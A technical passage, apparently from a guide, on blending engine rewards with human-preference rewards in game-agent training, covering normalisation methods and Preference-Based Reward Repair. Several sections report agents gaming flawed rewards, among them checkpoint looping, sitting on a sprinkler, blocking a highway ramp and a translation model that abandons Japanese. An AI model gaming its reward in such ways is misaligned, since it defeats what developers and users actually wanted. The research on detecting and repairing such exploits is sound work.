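When five requirements were combined, the agent learned to satisfy them all but stopped trying to reach the goal, since doing almost nothing breaks very few rules. The researchers fixed this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Learning was faster still when the multiplier for this constraint could also increase the weight on the main reward, which gives feedback on all progress toward the goal. In a larger map with uneven ground, buildings and jump pads, an agent trained this way completed the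 task under four constraints, though it needed up to 50 million training steps.

An impossible constraint can ruin training. Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground for the first 7.5 million steps, then replaced this with a feasible limit. By then, the constraint's multiplier had grown so large that learning collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the weights on the main reward and the constraints to always add up to one.

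Setting limits on averages carries another risk. Suppose the developer of the companion bot wants the best teamwork possible with an average of at least 28 hits per match. Balanced play meets this requirement and has a teamwork score of 0.4. A bot that plays protectively in 60% of matches and aggressively in the other 40% also averages 28 hits, but its teamwork score is 0.6. The mixed bot therefore scores higher under this constraint, even though teammates would never know which style of play to expect. Roy and colleagues point out that the best policy under constraints may have to be random. A developer who wants consistent play should also check how results vary between matches.

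All of their constraints used events that the engine can detect. With a hybrid reward, the developer must choose whether to constrain the engine reward or the preference reward. A minimum engine reward is easier to set, because hits and seconds have a clear meaning, unlike a reward model's numbers. But the agent then maximizes the preference reward, which encourages it to look for the reward model's errors. If the developer instead sets a minimum preference reward, the agent gains nothing by exceeding it, so it has less reason to search for extreme predictions. It could still use an error to reach the minimum.

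### Moving from the engine reward to the preference reward

A developer who already has a capable agent can change its objective in stages. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, call their version ALIGN-GAP. It starts with an agent trained on the engine reward and then uses

r = (1 − α) × r_E + α × r_C

where r_C is an adjusted preference reward and α rises from 0 to 1 during the second stage of training. The exchange rate therefore changes over time. For the companion bot, a unit of preference reward is worth one hit halfway through, nine hits at 90%, and an unlimited number at the end, when hits no longer count.

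The adjusted reward is the reward model's score for a stretch of the agent's play minus its score for the same states with the actions the original agent would have taken. If the original companion bot already shields teammates in some situation, the bot in training gets no extra reward for doing the same, so training concentrates on what it hasn't learned yet.

This approach assumes that the human examples show what people want. The reward model learns to give higher scores to human play than to the agent's play, without anyone comparing the two. It could therefore reward the agent for copying a player's clumsiness.

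Switching rewards suddenly can destroy an agent's existing skills. In one test, a simulated running robot had an engine return of 103, and the target player had 105. An agent that switched directly to the reward model finished about 105 points below the target, losing almost its entire return. ALIGN-GAP finished less than one point below. Liu and colleagues ranked nine agents, including the original and versions of ALIGN-GAP with parts removed, by how closely their scores matched the target player's under the player's own reward. ALIGN-GAP came first in 10 of 12 tests. Its average rank fell to 5.4 without the gradual transition and to 2.9 without the comparison to its former self, so the transition seems to matter more.

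The change doesn't have to be very slow. On the running robot, a schedule that raised α to 0.63 in the first fifth of training worked about as well as a steady increase.

For the robot tasks, these target players were other agents. The researchers trained them on altered engine rewards and collected ten episodes from each. For Atari, the researchers grouped recordings from an existing replay dataset by style. The results show that an agent can move towards a different style of play with little data, but since none of the target players were people, it remains untested whether human players would like how the agent plays.

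ALIGN-GAP also does nothing to protect the engine return. One target player for the running robot had no reward for moving forward and an engine return of only 2.2. ALIGN-GAP lowered the agent's engine return from 103 to about 1.3. That was the right outcome in this test, but it would be a bad result for a developer who wanted a fast robot with a slightly different gait. That developer could stop α below 1 or add a floor on the engine return. Some agents in the game Honor of Kings, covered later, switch between goals instead of blending them.

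### Learning from both without a reward model

The Dual-Feedback Actor, from Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, turns the engine reward into comparisons instead of turning human comparisons into a reward. The policy learns from both directly. When a person prefers action a to action b in the same state, the policy's own probabilities π supply the predicted chance of that choice:

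P(a preferred to b) = π(a)^α / (π(a)^α + π(b)^α)

In this formula, α controls how strongly differences in the policy's probabilities affect the prediction. If the companion bot shoots 80% of the time and shields 20%, and α is 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers shielding is 20%. If a rater prefers shielding, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the update makes shielding more likely. A similar formula works for longer sequences of play.

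To create comparisons from the engine reward, the method starts with the action the agent took in a stored state and uses the action from the most similar stored state as the alternative. It labels the action with the higher estimated engine return as preferred. If those estimates are poor early in training, the comparisons will be wrong.

Khorasani and colleagues proved that this can lead to the same policy as soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that maximises reward while keeping some randomness in the agent's actions. The proof assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and reflect the true long-term value of each action, so it covers cases where human and engine comparisons agree about what is valuable. A developer can't assume this agreement when people care about something the engine doesn't measure.

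If the two kinds of comparison disagree, the influence of each depends on how many there are. Khorasani and colleagues generated 256 engine comparisons for each update. Suppose a developer adds 16 human comparisons to every batch. If all the engine comparisons favour shooting and all the human ones favour shielding in the same situation, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference for shielding is 16/272. With α = 1, the bot shields about 6% of the time. To make the two actions equally likely, the developer would have to give each human comparison 16 times as much weight as each engine comparison.

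The experiments did not test this kind of conflict. In six simulated control tasks, agents learned from engine comparisons alone. They generally matched or beat soft actor-critic and trained more steadily. In a small grid world, agents learned from simulated human judgements and did better than agents trained with a separate reward model. The main grid-world result used the majority vote of 500 simulated annotators for each comparison, far more than any game studio could afford, but runs with fewer annotators showed the same pattern.

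*Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) shows why using both kinds of feedback can be better than using one in a simpler problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options. The agent can rule out each poor option with whichever kind of feedback does so with less regret, meaning the loss from not choosing the best option. Games are harder because each action also changes which situations come next.

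Leaving out the reward model removes one source of error. But a reward model can score play that nobody has judged, and a developer can inspect those scores or use them to train another agent. In the Dual-Feedback Actor, which has no reward model, human preferences exist only in the original comparisons and the policy.

### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule depends mainly on whether people's judgements should help the agent reach the engine's goal or change that goal. If they should change it and performance still matters, an engine floor is usually the best place to start, because a designer can say how many seconds or points to give up for style. If the engine reward is wrong in certain situations, the developer can instead train a model to correct it, which a later section covers.

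| Rule | When to use it | What the developer sets | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The rewards mostly agree, or the developer can afford to test several weights | One weight | The agent ignores one reward or jumps between extremes |
| Action biasing or control sharing | Human advice should speed up learning of the engine's goal | The strength of the advice and how quickly it fades | Any style that costs engine reward fades too |
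| Potential-based shaping | The engine's goal is right, but its reward is too rare | A potential for each state | No lasting effect on a flawed engine goal |
| Engine floor | A human style may cost a limited amount of performance | The lowest acceptable engine reward | The agent uses the remaining freedom to exploit the reward model |
| Adaptive multipliers | The agent must respect several measurable limits | A limit for each behaviour | An impossible limit disrupts training, or the agent obeys the limits and neglects the task |
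| Gradual switch | Human preferences should replace the engine's goal in a trained agent | The schedule and the final mix | The agent loses engine performance that the developer wanted to keep |
| Dual-Feedback Actor | Human and engine comparisons mostly agree, and the developer doesn't need a reusable reward model | The share of each kind of comparison, and α | The more numerous comparisons dominate |

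## When frequent engine rewards drown out rare human preferences

An agent trained on the sum of an engine reward and a preference reward can ignore people's judgements even when the developer has weighted the two sensibly. The engine reward can still dominate learning because it is larger, varies more between matches, or arrives sooner. A preference reward can dominate for the same reasons, as the style reward did in Microsoft's navigation study, but engine rewards tend to be larger and more frequent.

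### Scale, variance and timing

In many algorithms, the size of an update grows in proportion to the return, as *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The growth is steeper in a *value network*, which many agents use to predict the return from each state. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed that doubling the returns doubles the updates to this network's last layer but quadruples those to earlier layers. If one value network predicts the companion bot's hits and teamwork together, it will learn mostly about hits, because an error of 30 hits gives a squared error of 900, while an error of half a point of teamwork gives 0.25.

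A reward that the agent receives regardless of its actions can still slow training until the value network learns to predict it. The Atari game Skiing gives a large negative reward at every step. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), a network whose predictions start near zero can need 500 million frames before its average prediction is accurate.

Once the algorithm subtracts an accurate average, adding a constant to either reward has no effect, and the reward that varies more has the larger influence. Putting both rewards on the same scale is therefore not enough to balance them. Suppose hits and teamwork are both scored from 0 to 1. If hit scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 while the reward model scores teamwork between 0.48 and 0.52 in nearly every match, most of the difference between two matches' totals comes from hits.

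Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, saw this when they trained language models to translate English into readable Japanese. The reward added an accuracy score to a readability score. Both averaged about two thirds before training, but readability consistently varied more in the model whose training they tracked. Training improved readability but reduced accuracy. Another model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered one request with a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

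Timing can favour the engine even when scale and variance do not. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 600 steps from now counts for 0.99^600 of its value, or about 0.24%. One point at every step over the same period is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^599 = (1 − 0.99^600) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 99.8

Suppose raters score the companion bot's teamwork at the end of a 600-step match, and the bot can raise that score by 1 if it gives up one hit now. At the start of the match, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the weight on teamwork is above about 416. With 60 steps left, a weight of 1.9 is enough. A bot trained with a weight of 10 would make the sacrifice only in the last 229 steps, so it would play selfishly for more than half the match.

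Raising the discount factor to 0.999 increases the weight of the final score at the start of the match from 0.24% to 55%, but returns that reach further ahead are noisier and harder to learn from. The developer can also give the preference reward during the match by using a reward model to score every step.

### The same four matches, normalised in two ways

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for training language models, needs no value network. It runs the policy several times on the same task and compares the results. In a game, each group could consist of matches with the same map, teammates and starting position. If match i has a total reward R_i, its advantage is

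A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every action in the match receives this advantage, so a score at the end counts as much as a hit at the start. That removes the timing problem but not the problem of variance. Suppose the companion bot plays four matches, and the developer simply adds hits and teamwork:

| Match | Hits | Teamwork | Total | Advantage if the developer adds first, then normalises | Advantage if the developer normalises each reward, then adds |
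|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | +1 | 301 | +0.02 | +1.41 |
| B | 360 | −1 | 359 | +1.40 | 0 |
| C | 240 | 0 | 240 | −1.43 | −1.41 |
| D | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The totals average 300 and have a standard deviation of 42.08. Match B is 59 above the average, so its advantage is 59/42.08, or +1.40. Training therefore makes the actions in Match B, which raters disliked, much more likely, and has almost no effect on those in the match they liked.

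If the developer normalises the rewards separately, the hits become 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, and the teamwork scores become +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. Adding them gives the last column. Match A now has the highest advantage, while the extra hits in match B exactly offset its poor teamwork. To discourage match B, the developer can double the weight on the normalised teamwork score, which changes the advantages of A and B to +2.83 and −1.41. The developer must apply the weight after normalising, because normalising cancels any earlier weight.

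A fixed weight of 60 on the raw teamwork score would have given the same advantages as those in the last column, since the hits vary 60 times as much as the teamwork scores. Normalising sets this weight automatically and recalculates it for every group.

Ichihara and colleagues derived a formula for how closely the advantage follows each reward when the developer adds first. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is

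(σ_i² + c_i) / (σ_i × σ)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, c_i is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. In the four matches, this correlation is almost exactly 1 for hits and −0.49 for teamwork. The teamwork reward is not merely too weak to matter here. Matches with more hits had worse teamwork, so training on the total lowers it. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.5.

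### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested separate normalisation on language models. Their method normalises each reward within its group, adds the results, and then normalises the sum over the whole training batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without the last step, some training runs failed to converge.

The GDPO paper's main argument against adding rewards before normalizing them is that this loses information. Suppose a model gives two answers, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first answer earns nothing, the advantages are the same whether the second earns one point or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. With GDPO, the gap between the two answers' advantages is twice as large when the second earns both points as when it earns one.

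The table shows some of the results. The maths models had to answer within 4,000 tokens, and the coding models also had a length limit.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
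| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Over the length limit | 83.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO usually improved at least one measure without making another much worse, but most of the gains were small. On AIME, its main benefit was that models lost less accuracy when they learned to write shorter answers. On a few other maths tests, the larger models were slightly more accurate with GRPO.

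The tool-using task had a much smaller version of the companion bot's mismatch in scale. Correctness earned between −3 and 3 points, and format earned 0 or 1. When Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model produced the correct format 0% of the time. The division doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group, so the failure probably came from the balance between groups. When every answer in a group is equally correct, dividing scales up the remaining differences in format to match the differences in other groups. Without the division, those groups have little effect on training. The equivalent for the companion bot would be a group in which every match has the same number of hits, which will be rare in a game where the bot lands hundreds.

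In the maths experiments, a reward also dominated because it was easier to earn. The rewards for correctness and length were each 0 or 1, so their scales were equal. But writing a shorter answer is easier than solving a hard problem, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The model clearly started writing longer answers only when the weight was 0.25.

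Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When answers received the length reward only if they were also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could similarly reward the companion bot for hits only in matches with a teamwork score of at least 0. The totals for the four matches would become 301, −1, 240 and 300, so match B would have by far the lowest advantage. But matches A and D would still differ by only one point, and the bot would learn to avoid being disliked without learning to be a good teammate. If the untrained bot rarely reaches the threshold, it will also receive too little reward for hits to learn to fight.

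*Decomposer* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that converts music into programs, and *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) has used it for image captions. *BalCapRL* is more relevant to preference rewards because its captions earned scores on a continuous scale rather than 0 or 1. It proves that when a developer adds the rewards before normalizing them, an answer's advantage depends only on its total, given the other answers in the group. Two captions with the same total receive the same advantage, however different their accuracy and fluency. This is a flaw only if the weights are wrong. If a developer really would trade ten hits for one unit of teamwork, two matches with equal totals should count equally, and GDPO would not preserve that trade-off.

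None of these experiments trained a game agent. The closest to a game is a test by Ichihara and colleagues in which an agent repeatedly chose among 50 options. Each option had a fixed quality, which three rewards measured with random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 in the first reward, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third, and a tenth of the first reward was also subtracted from the second. Agents trained on the sum of the rewards improved the second and third slowly or not at all, while agents improved all three when each reward was normalised separately. Noise in the first reward hid the information in the others, even though the same option had the highest expected value for all three and the agent never had to sacrifice one reward for another.

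### CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, published in September 2026, keep the total reward and change only the number that divides it. Instead of the standard deviation of the total, they use the square root of the sum of all entries in the table of correlations between rewards. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / √(2 + 2ρ)

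If a developer accidentally includes the same reward twice, ρ is 1 and the divisor is 2, which cancels the doubling. Conflicting rewards have a smaller divisor, so they produce larger updates.

This does not help the companion bot. In the four matches, ρ is −0.5 and the divisor is 1, so the advantages are +1, +59, −60 and 0. Training still strongly reinforces match B. Hu and colleagues show that, within any group, their advantages are GRPO's multiplied by one positive number. The method can therefore change how much a group counts in the batch, but not which of the group's matches training encourages.

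It nevertheless did well in their experiments. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with it solved 24.1% of 228 LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. Its average score over four coding tests was 51.5%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model beat GRPO by only 0.8 percentage points. On a tool-using task, the share of completely correct calls rose from 63.4% to 67.6% for one model, but the test set had only 80 examples, so the difference is about three examples. When agents had to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions, a combined score rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter one.

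These results don't show that CorrGRPO would stop frequent engine rewards from drowning out rare human preferences. The coding reward combined seven scores between 0 and 1 with hand-chosen weights from 0.05 to 0.60, so none was hundreds of times larger than another. CorrGRPO also keeps the developer's weights, which helps when they are right, but the companion bot's developer would need to correct theirs first.

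### PopArt and separate value estimates

The best evidence from games concerns PopArt, a method for agents with a value network. Earlier Atari agents handled large scores by clipping every reward to between −1 and +1. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping makes a ghost worth up to 1,600 points count the same as a pellet. Clipping also doesn't correct for how often a reward occurs, so if the companion bot earns one point per hit, 300 hits still add up to 300.

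PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced, keeps the original rewards and normalises the returns that the value network learns to predict, using their tracked mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network outputs a normalised prediction n, and the predicted return is v = σn + μ. When μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that v stays the same. For example, if μ is 200, σ is 100 and the network outputs 1, the predicted return is 300. If μ then rises to 400 and σ to 200, the adjusted network outputs −0.5, and the predicted return is still 300.

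The adjustment matters when a rare, very large reward appears. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to predict numbers up to 1,023, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. Normalising without the adjustment made learning faster, but predictions for the small numbers became much worse after each large one. PopArt mostly avoided this problem.

An agent using PopArt scored at least as well as one with clipped rewards in 32 of 57 Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it quickly shot the mothership to reach the next level, but it scored less in the long run than the agent with clipped rewards, which shot at anything that moved. With a discount factor of 0.99, both agents gave significant weight only to rewards in roughly the next dozen seconds, so normalising could not make the PopArt agent account for the points it would lose later.

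Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, then trained one agent on all 57 games at once, with a separate value estimate, μ and σ for each game. They point out that the size of the updates from a game depends on the scale of its rewards, how rare they are and how well the agent already plays. A weight on human preferences chosen when the companion bot lands five hits per match may therefore be far too small when it lands 300.

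| Training on 57 Atari games | Median score without PopArt | Median score with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |

In these scores, 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. With the original rewards, the agent without PopArt learned almost nothing in a typical game because other games produced much larger updates.

A developer could use the same design for a hybrid reward, with separate value estimates for the engine return G_E and the preference return G_P:

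A = w_E × (G_E − v_E) / σ_E + w_P × (G_P − v_P) / σ_P

The two estimates can also have different discount factors, such as 0.99 for hits and 0.999 for a teamwork score at the end of the match, which reduces the timing problem.

But this goes beyond what Hessel and colleagues tested. Their games competed for the capacity of one network, but each game had its own situations, so the agent could hunt ghosts in one and shoot spaceships in another. Here, hits and teamwork compete for the same action at the same moment, and the normalised weights determine which one the bot favours. Another problem is that σ_E measures variation in returns from any cause. The companion bot has fewer hits still to come near the end of a match, whatever it does, and this variation increases σ_E, which may weaken the engine reward more than the developer wants. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences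 G_E − v_E would avoid this.

PopArt may not help when a reward is too small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on the simple game Catch at different reward scales. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, the agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, it played about as badly as random either way. One possible reason is that programmers often set a minimum for σ to avoid dividing by nearly zero, which would stop PopArt from enlarging very small rewards. The preference reward is usually the small one, so a developer should check that normalising brings it up to the intended size.

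### Freezing the statistics

When rewards are normalised with a mean and standard deviation that change during training, the same behaviour can earn different rewards at different times. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this especially troublesome early in training, when the policy changes quickly. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, they trained a medical question-answering model at Alibaba. They measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, using the model's answers before reinforcement learning, and kept those values throughout training. They also limited each normalised reward to a fixed range, for example −5 to +5.

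Frozen statistics keep the relative weight of hits and teamwork stable, but they can become outdated because a game agent can improve far more than a language model that already answers medical questions. Suppose an untrained companion bot lands 10 hits per match on average, with a standard deviation of 5. When it later lands between 240 and 360, its normalised hit scores lie between 46 and 70. If normalised scores are capped at 5, these all become 5, so the bot no longer gains anything from better shooting. Without a cap, the hits drown out teamwork again. It is therefore better to measure the statistics on an agent that can already play, such as one trained by imitation, and to measure them again if its scores leave the original range.

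### The costs of normalising

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, including meaningless ones. If the reward model predicts teamwork scores of 0.501, 0.499, 0.500 and 0.500 for four matches, normalisation turns them into +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, the same values it gives for the clear judgements of +1, −1, 0 and 0 in the earlier example. The bot would then learn from the reward model's random errors as if raters had strongly preferred one match.

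Most programs add a small constant ε to the standard deviation, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes as the safeguard for nearly constant rewards. This works only if ε is large enough. With ε = 0.000001, the first match in this example still has a value of 1.41. With ε = 0.05, its value falls to 0.02, while the clear judgement of +1 still has a value of 1.32. A developer could choose ε by measuring how much several separately trained reward models disagree about the same match.

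Adding the rewards before normalizing them also causes a problem when differences in one nearly cancel differences in the other. The total then hardly varies, and dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies whatever difference remains. For example, if one match earns 1.00 from the engine and 0 from the preference reward, and another earns 0 and 1.01, the 0.01 difference in their totals produces a full-sized update.

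Separate normalisation also changes the objective. A second group might have the same teamwork scores as before but 300, 302, 298 and 300 hits. Its separately normalised advantages would again be +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Training would treat match B the same in both groups, even though its poor teamwork came with 60 extra hits in the first and only two in the second. One unit of teamwork is therefore worth 60 hits in the first group and two in the second. With statistics frozen at the first group's values, match B in the second group would have an advantage of −1.37, which is probably closer to what a designer would want.

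Forcing the rewards to have equal influence can make training unstable. Xu and colleagues tried continually adjusting the weights so that each reward contributed the same share of the total. The model learned formatting quickly, so the controller cut that weight and raised the weight on harder medical goals. The model couldn't yet learn much from those, so the higher weight mostly amplified noise. The model then forgot the formatting, the controller raised that weight again, and the cycle repeated. Training was steadier with a different scheme, which gave more weight to rewards that were far below their target or had low predicted scores, and less to rewards that duplicated others. On 100 difficult medical questions, physicians found 9 severe errors with this scheme and 21 with equal contributions.

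### What to log during training

The total reward can rise steadily while the agent ignores people's preferences, so a developer has to record the engine and preference rewards separately. The last column is calculated from the four matches with the rewards added first, except for the discounted return, which is calculated from the earlier 600-step match.

| What to log | Warning sign | Companion bot |
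|---|---|---|
| Average of each raw reward | Hits rise while teamwork stays flat or falls | Needs several rounds of matches |
| Standard deviation of each reward after weighting | One is many times the other | 42.4 for hits, 0.71 for teamwork |
| Correlation of each reward with the advantage | Near zero or negative for the preference reward | +1.00 for hits, −0.49 for teamwork |
| Disliked matches with a positive advantage | A large or growing share | 1 of 1 |
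| Discounted return from each reward at the start of a match | Almost nothing from the preference reward | 0.0024 for a final teamwork score of +1 |
| Groups in which the preference reward varies less than its noise | A large share, if the developer normalises | 0 of 1 |

Normalised rewards always average zero, so the raw averages are needed to show whether the agent is improving. A negative correlation in one group may be chance, but one that persists for thousands of matches means training is pushing the agent away from what the raters prefer.

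Two published measures can mislead. Xu and colleagues calculated each reward's contribution as its weighted average divided by the sum of the weighted averages. The average teamwork score in the four matches is 0, so its contribution would be 0% at any weight, even one large enough to control the advantages. *LightningRL* (2026), a method for language models that generate several tokens at once, reports the share of pairs in a group whose advantages are nearly equal. With a threshold of 0.05, the companion bot's share is one in six whether the developer adds or normalises first. Adding first makes matches A and D nearly equal, which hides a difference in teamwork between two matches with the same number of hits. Normalising first makes B and D equal because good shooting offsets poor teamwork. A developer therefore needs to check which pairs have become equal as well as how many.

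A preference reward can vary enough in the logs and still have little effect on the policy. To check, the developer can occasionally compute the update for the same batch twice, with and without the preference reward. If the two updates are almost identical over many batches, the agent is learning almost entirely from the engine rewards.

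## Using human preferences to correct an engine reward

Balancing two rewards does not repair either one. If the companion bot earns points from a harmless enemy that keeps reappearing, normalising those points only changes how strongly they compete with teamwork. A developer can instead keep the engine reward and train a network to correct it where it conflicts with people's judgements:

r = r_E + g

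The correction g, or *residual reward*, can be positive, negative or zero at each step. The formula resembles a weighted sum, but g is trained with the engine reward included: the Bradley-Terry model predicts each of people's choices from the total, r_E + g. The network therefore only has to learn what the engine reward gets wrong, and people's choices determine the size of the correction. In a weighted sum, the reward model is trained to predict those choices without the engine reward, and the developer then chooses a weight.

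Correcting an engine reward with human preferences can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when the reward has few errors. Suppose an agent chooses once among 100 options, and the engine reward ranks a bad option first and the best one second. One comparison that moves the bad option below the best one is enough to fix the agent's choice. Without the engine reward, finding the best of 100 options takes at least 99 comparisons, even if raters never make mistakes. An engine reward can also help the agent play competently sooner, which gives raters more useful play to judge.

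The saving disappears if the engine reward carries little information about the goal. It can also disappear if the reward traps the agent in an exploit, because raters then never see the play they would have preferred.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, designed a method for rewards that agents already exploit. Preference-Based Reward Repair needs a flawed reward and a reference policy, such as an older bot or one that imitates a few human games. Each round has four steps:

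1. Train an agent on the current reward, which in the first round is the original one.
2. Record episodes of this agent and of the reference policy.
3. Ask raters to compare each of the agent's episodes with each of the reference policy's.
4. Fit a new correction g to all the comparisons collected so far, and add it to the original reward.

Step 3 exposes exploits because the agent's episodes show whatever the current reward encourages most, while the reference policy's episodes show an alternative.

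The correction minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss, calculated from the corrected reward. It pushes the total to agree with the raters.
- L⁺ is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly, where g(A) is the sum of the corrections in episode A. It discourages changes to a reward that works.
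- L⁻ is the average of g(preferred episode)² over pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly. It discourages raising the reward of the better episode, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the worse one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this order because most known exploits come from rewards that overvalue something. Raising the better episode's reward would also fix the ranking, but that episode usually comes from the reference policy, which may be mediocre, and the agent would learn to copy that policy. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so later corrections can also raise rewards that are too low.

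### A repeatable checkpoint bonus

Suppose a racing game gives 1 point each time a car crosses a checkpoint and 3 points for finishing. The agent crosses one checkpoint ten times without finishing and earns 10 points. The reference policy crosses three checkpoints, finishes, and earns 6. A faster route with four checkpoints would earn 7, but neither policy has taken it.

A rater prefers the reference policy's episode. The original reward gives that choice a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. To raise it to 95%, the correction has to turn the looping episode's 4-point lead into a 3-point deficit, a change of 7 points.

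| Behaviour | Original reward | After lowering the loop by 7 | After raising the reference episode by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop through one checkpoint | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Reference policy's route | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Faster route, not yet tried | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Both corrections explain the rater's choice equally well. But lowering the loop's reward makes the faster route the best, while raising the reference episode's reward makes the agent copy the slower one (assuming the extra reward falls on parts of the track the faster route avoids). L⁻ is 0 for the first correction and 49 for the second, so training favours the first.

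The repair may be incomplete, though. If the correction spreads the 7 points evenly over the nine repeated crossings, each repeat still earns 1 − 7/9, or 0.22 points. An agent that takes the faster route and loops four times on the way would earn about 7.9. Raters might still prefer this to the slow reference episode, and the original reward would also rank it higher. L⁺ would then pull the penalty on repeats back towards zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agent overtakes the reference policy but never reaches the best behaviour, because comparisons with it no longer reveal the agent's remaining faults. Using a better reference policy, or comparing some of the agent's own episodes with each other, might help.

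The network's input must also include which checkpoints the car has already crossed. Otherwise the network can't distinguish a first crossing from a repeat, and can only change the value of every crossing. In this example, a developer who has noticed the loop can reward each checkpoint only once. Learning a correction is more useful when people can recognise bad play but can't easily write a rule against it.

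### What the experiments found

The tests used a small gridworld and three simulators from the work of Pan and colleagues. The tests did not include Riverraid, the only commercial game in that work.

| Environment | Flaw in the original reward | What the agent learned | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
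| Blood glucose control | Puts treatment costs first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks a ramp so that other cars can't join the highway | 361 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

A program, not a person, generated every label comparing episodes, using the true reward with some randomness. It is therefore still unknown whether the method works with human raters or in commercial games.

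Human raters could find the task demanding. The 361 comparisons come from 38 episodes and the 6,241 from 158, so they could instead watch each episode once and rank or score it. But that would give fewer independent judgements than the experiments used, so mistakes would average out less.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with five others. One trained the agent on the flawed reward but penalised it for moving too far from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from comparisons alone, one with the penalty and one without. The last two learned a correction with the ordinary loss, one with the penalty and one without. An agent trained on the true reward provided an upper bound on performance.

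The main results average three training runs. After two rounds, reward repair beat every alternative in every environment except traffic, where it matched learning from comparisons alone. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives in every environment, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in each one. The researchers later ran six more random seeds for the methods that use comparisons. Across all nine seeds, reward repair was significantly better than each of these alternatives in at least one round in every environment except traffic. None of them was significantly better than reward repair after labelling began.

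The gridworld shows how the other methods can fail. After about 1,800 comparisons, the method that used only comparisons had learned that visiting more tomatoes was better. But it rewarded the agent for being on any tomato's square, so the agent stayed on one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of error, in which a reward partly measures how promising a situation is instead of what the agent has achieved. In some environments, mixing the two even slightly produces very bad behaviour.

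The ordinary correction method failed because its agent kept heading for the sprinkler. Raters preferred episodes in which it passed more tomatoes on the way, so those squares gained reward, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

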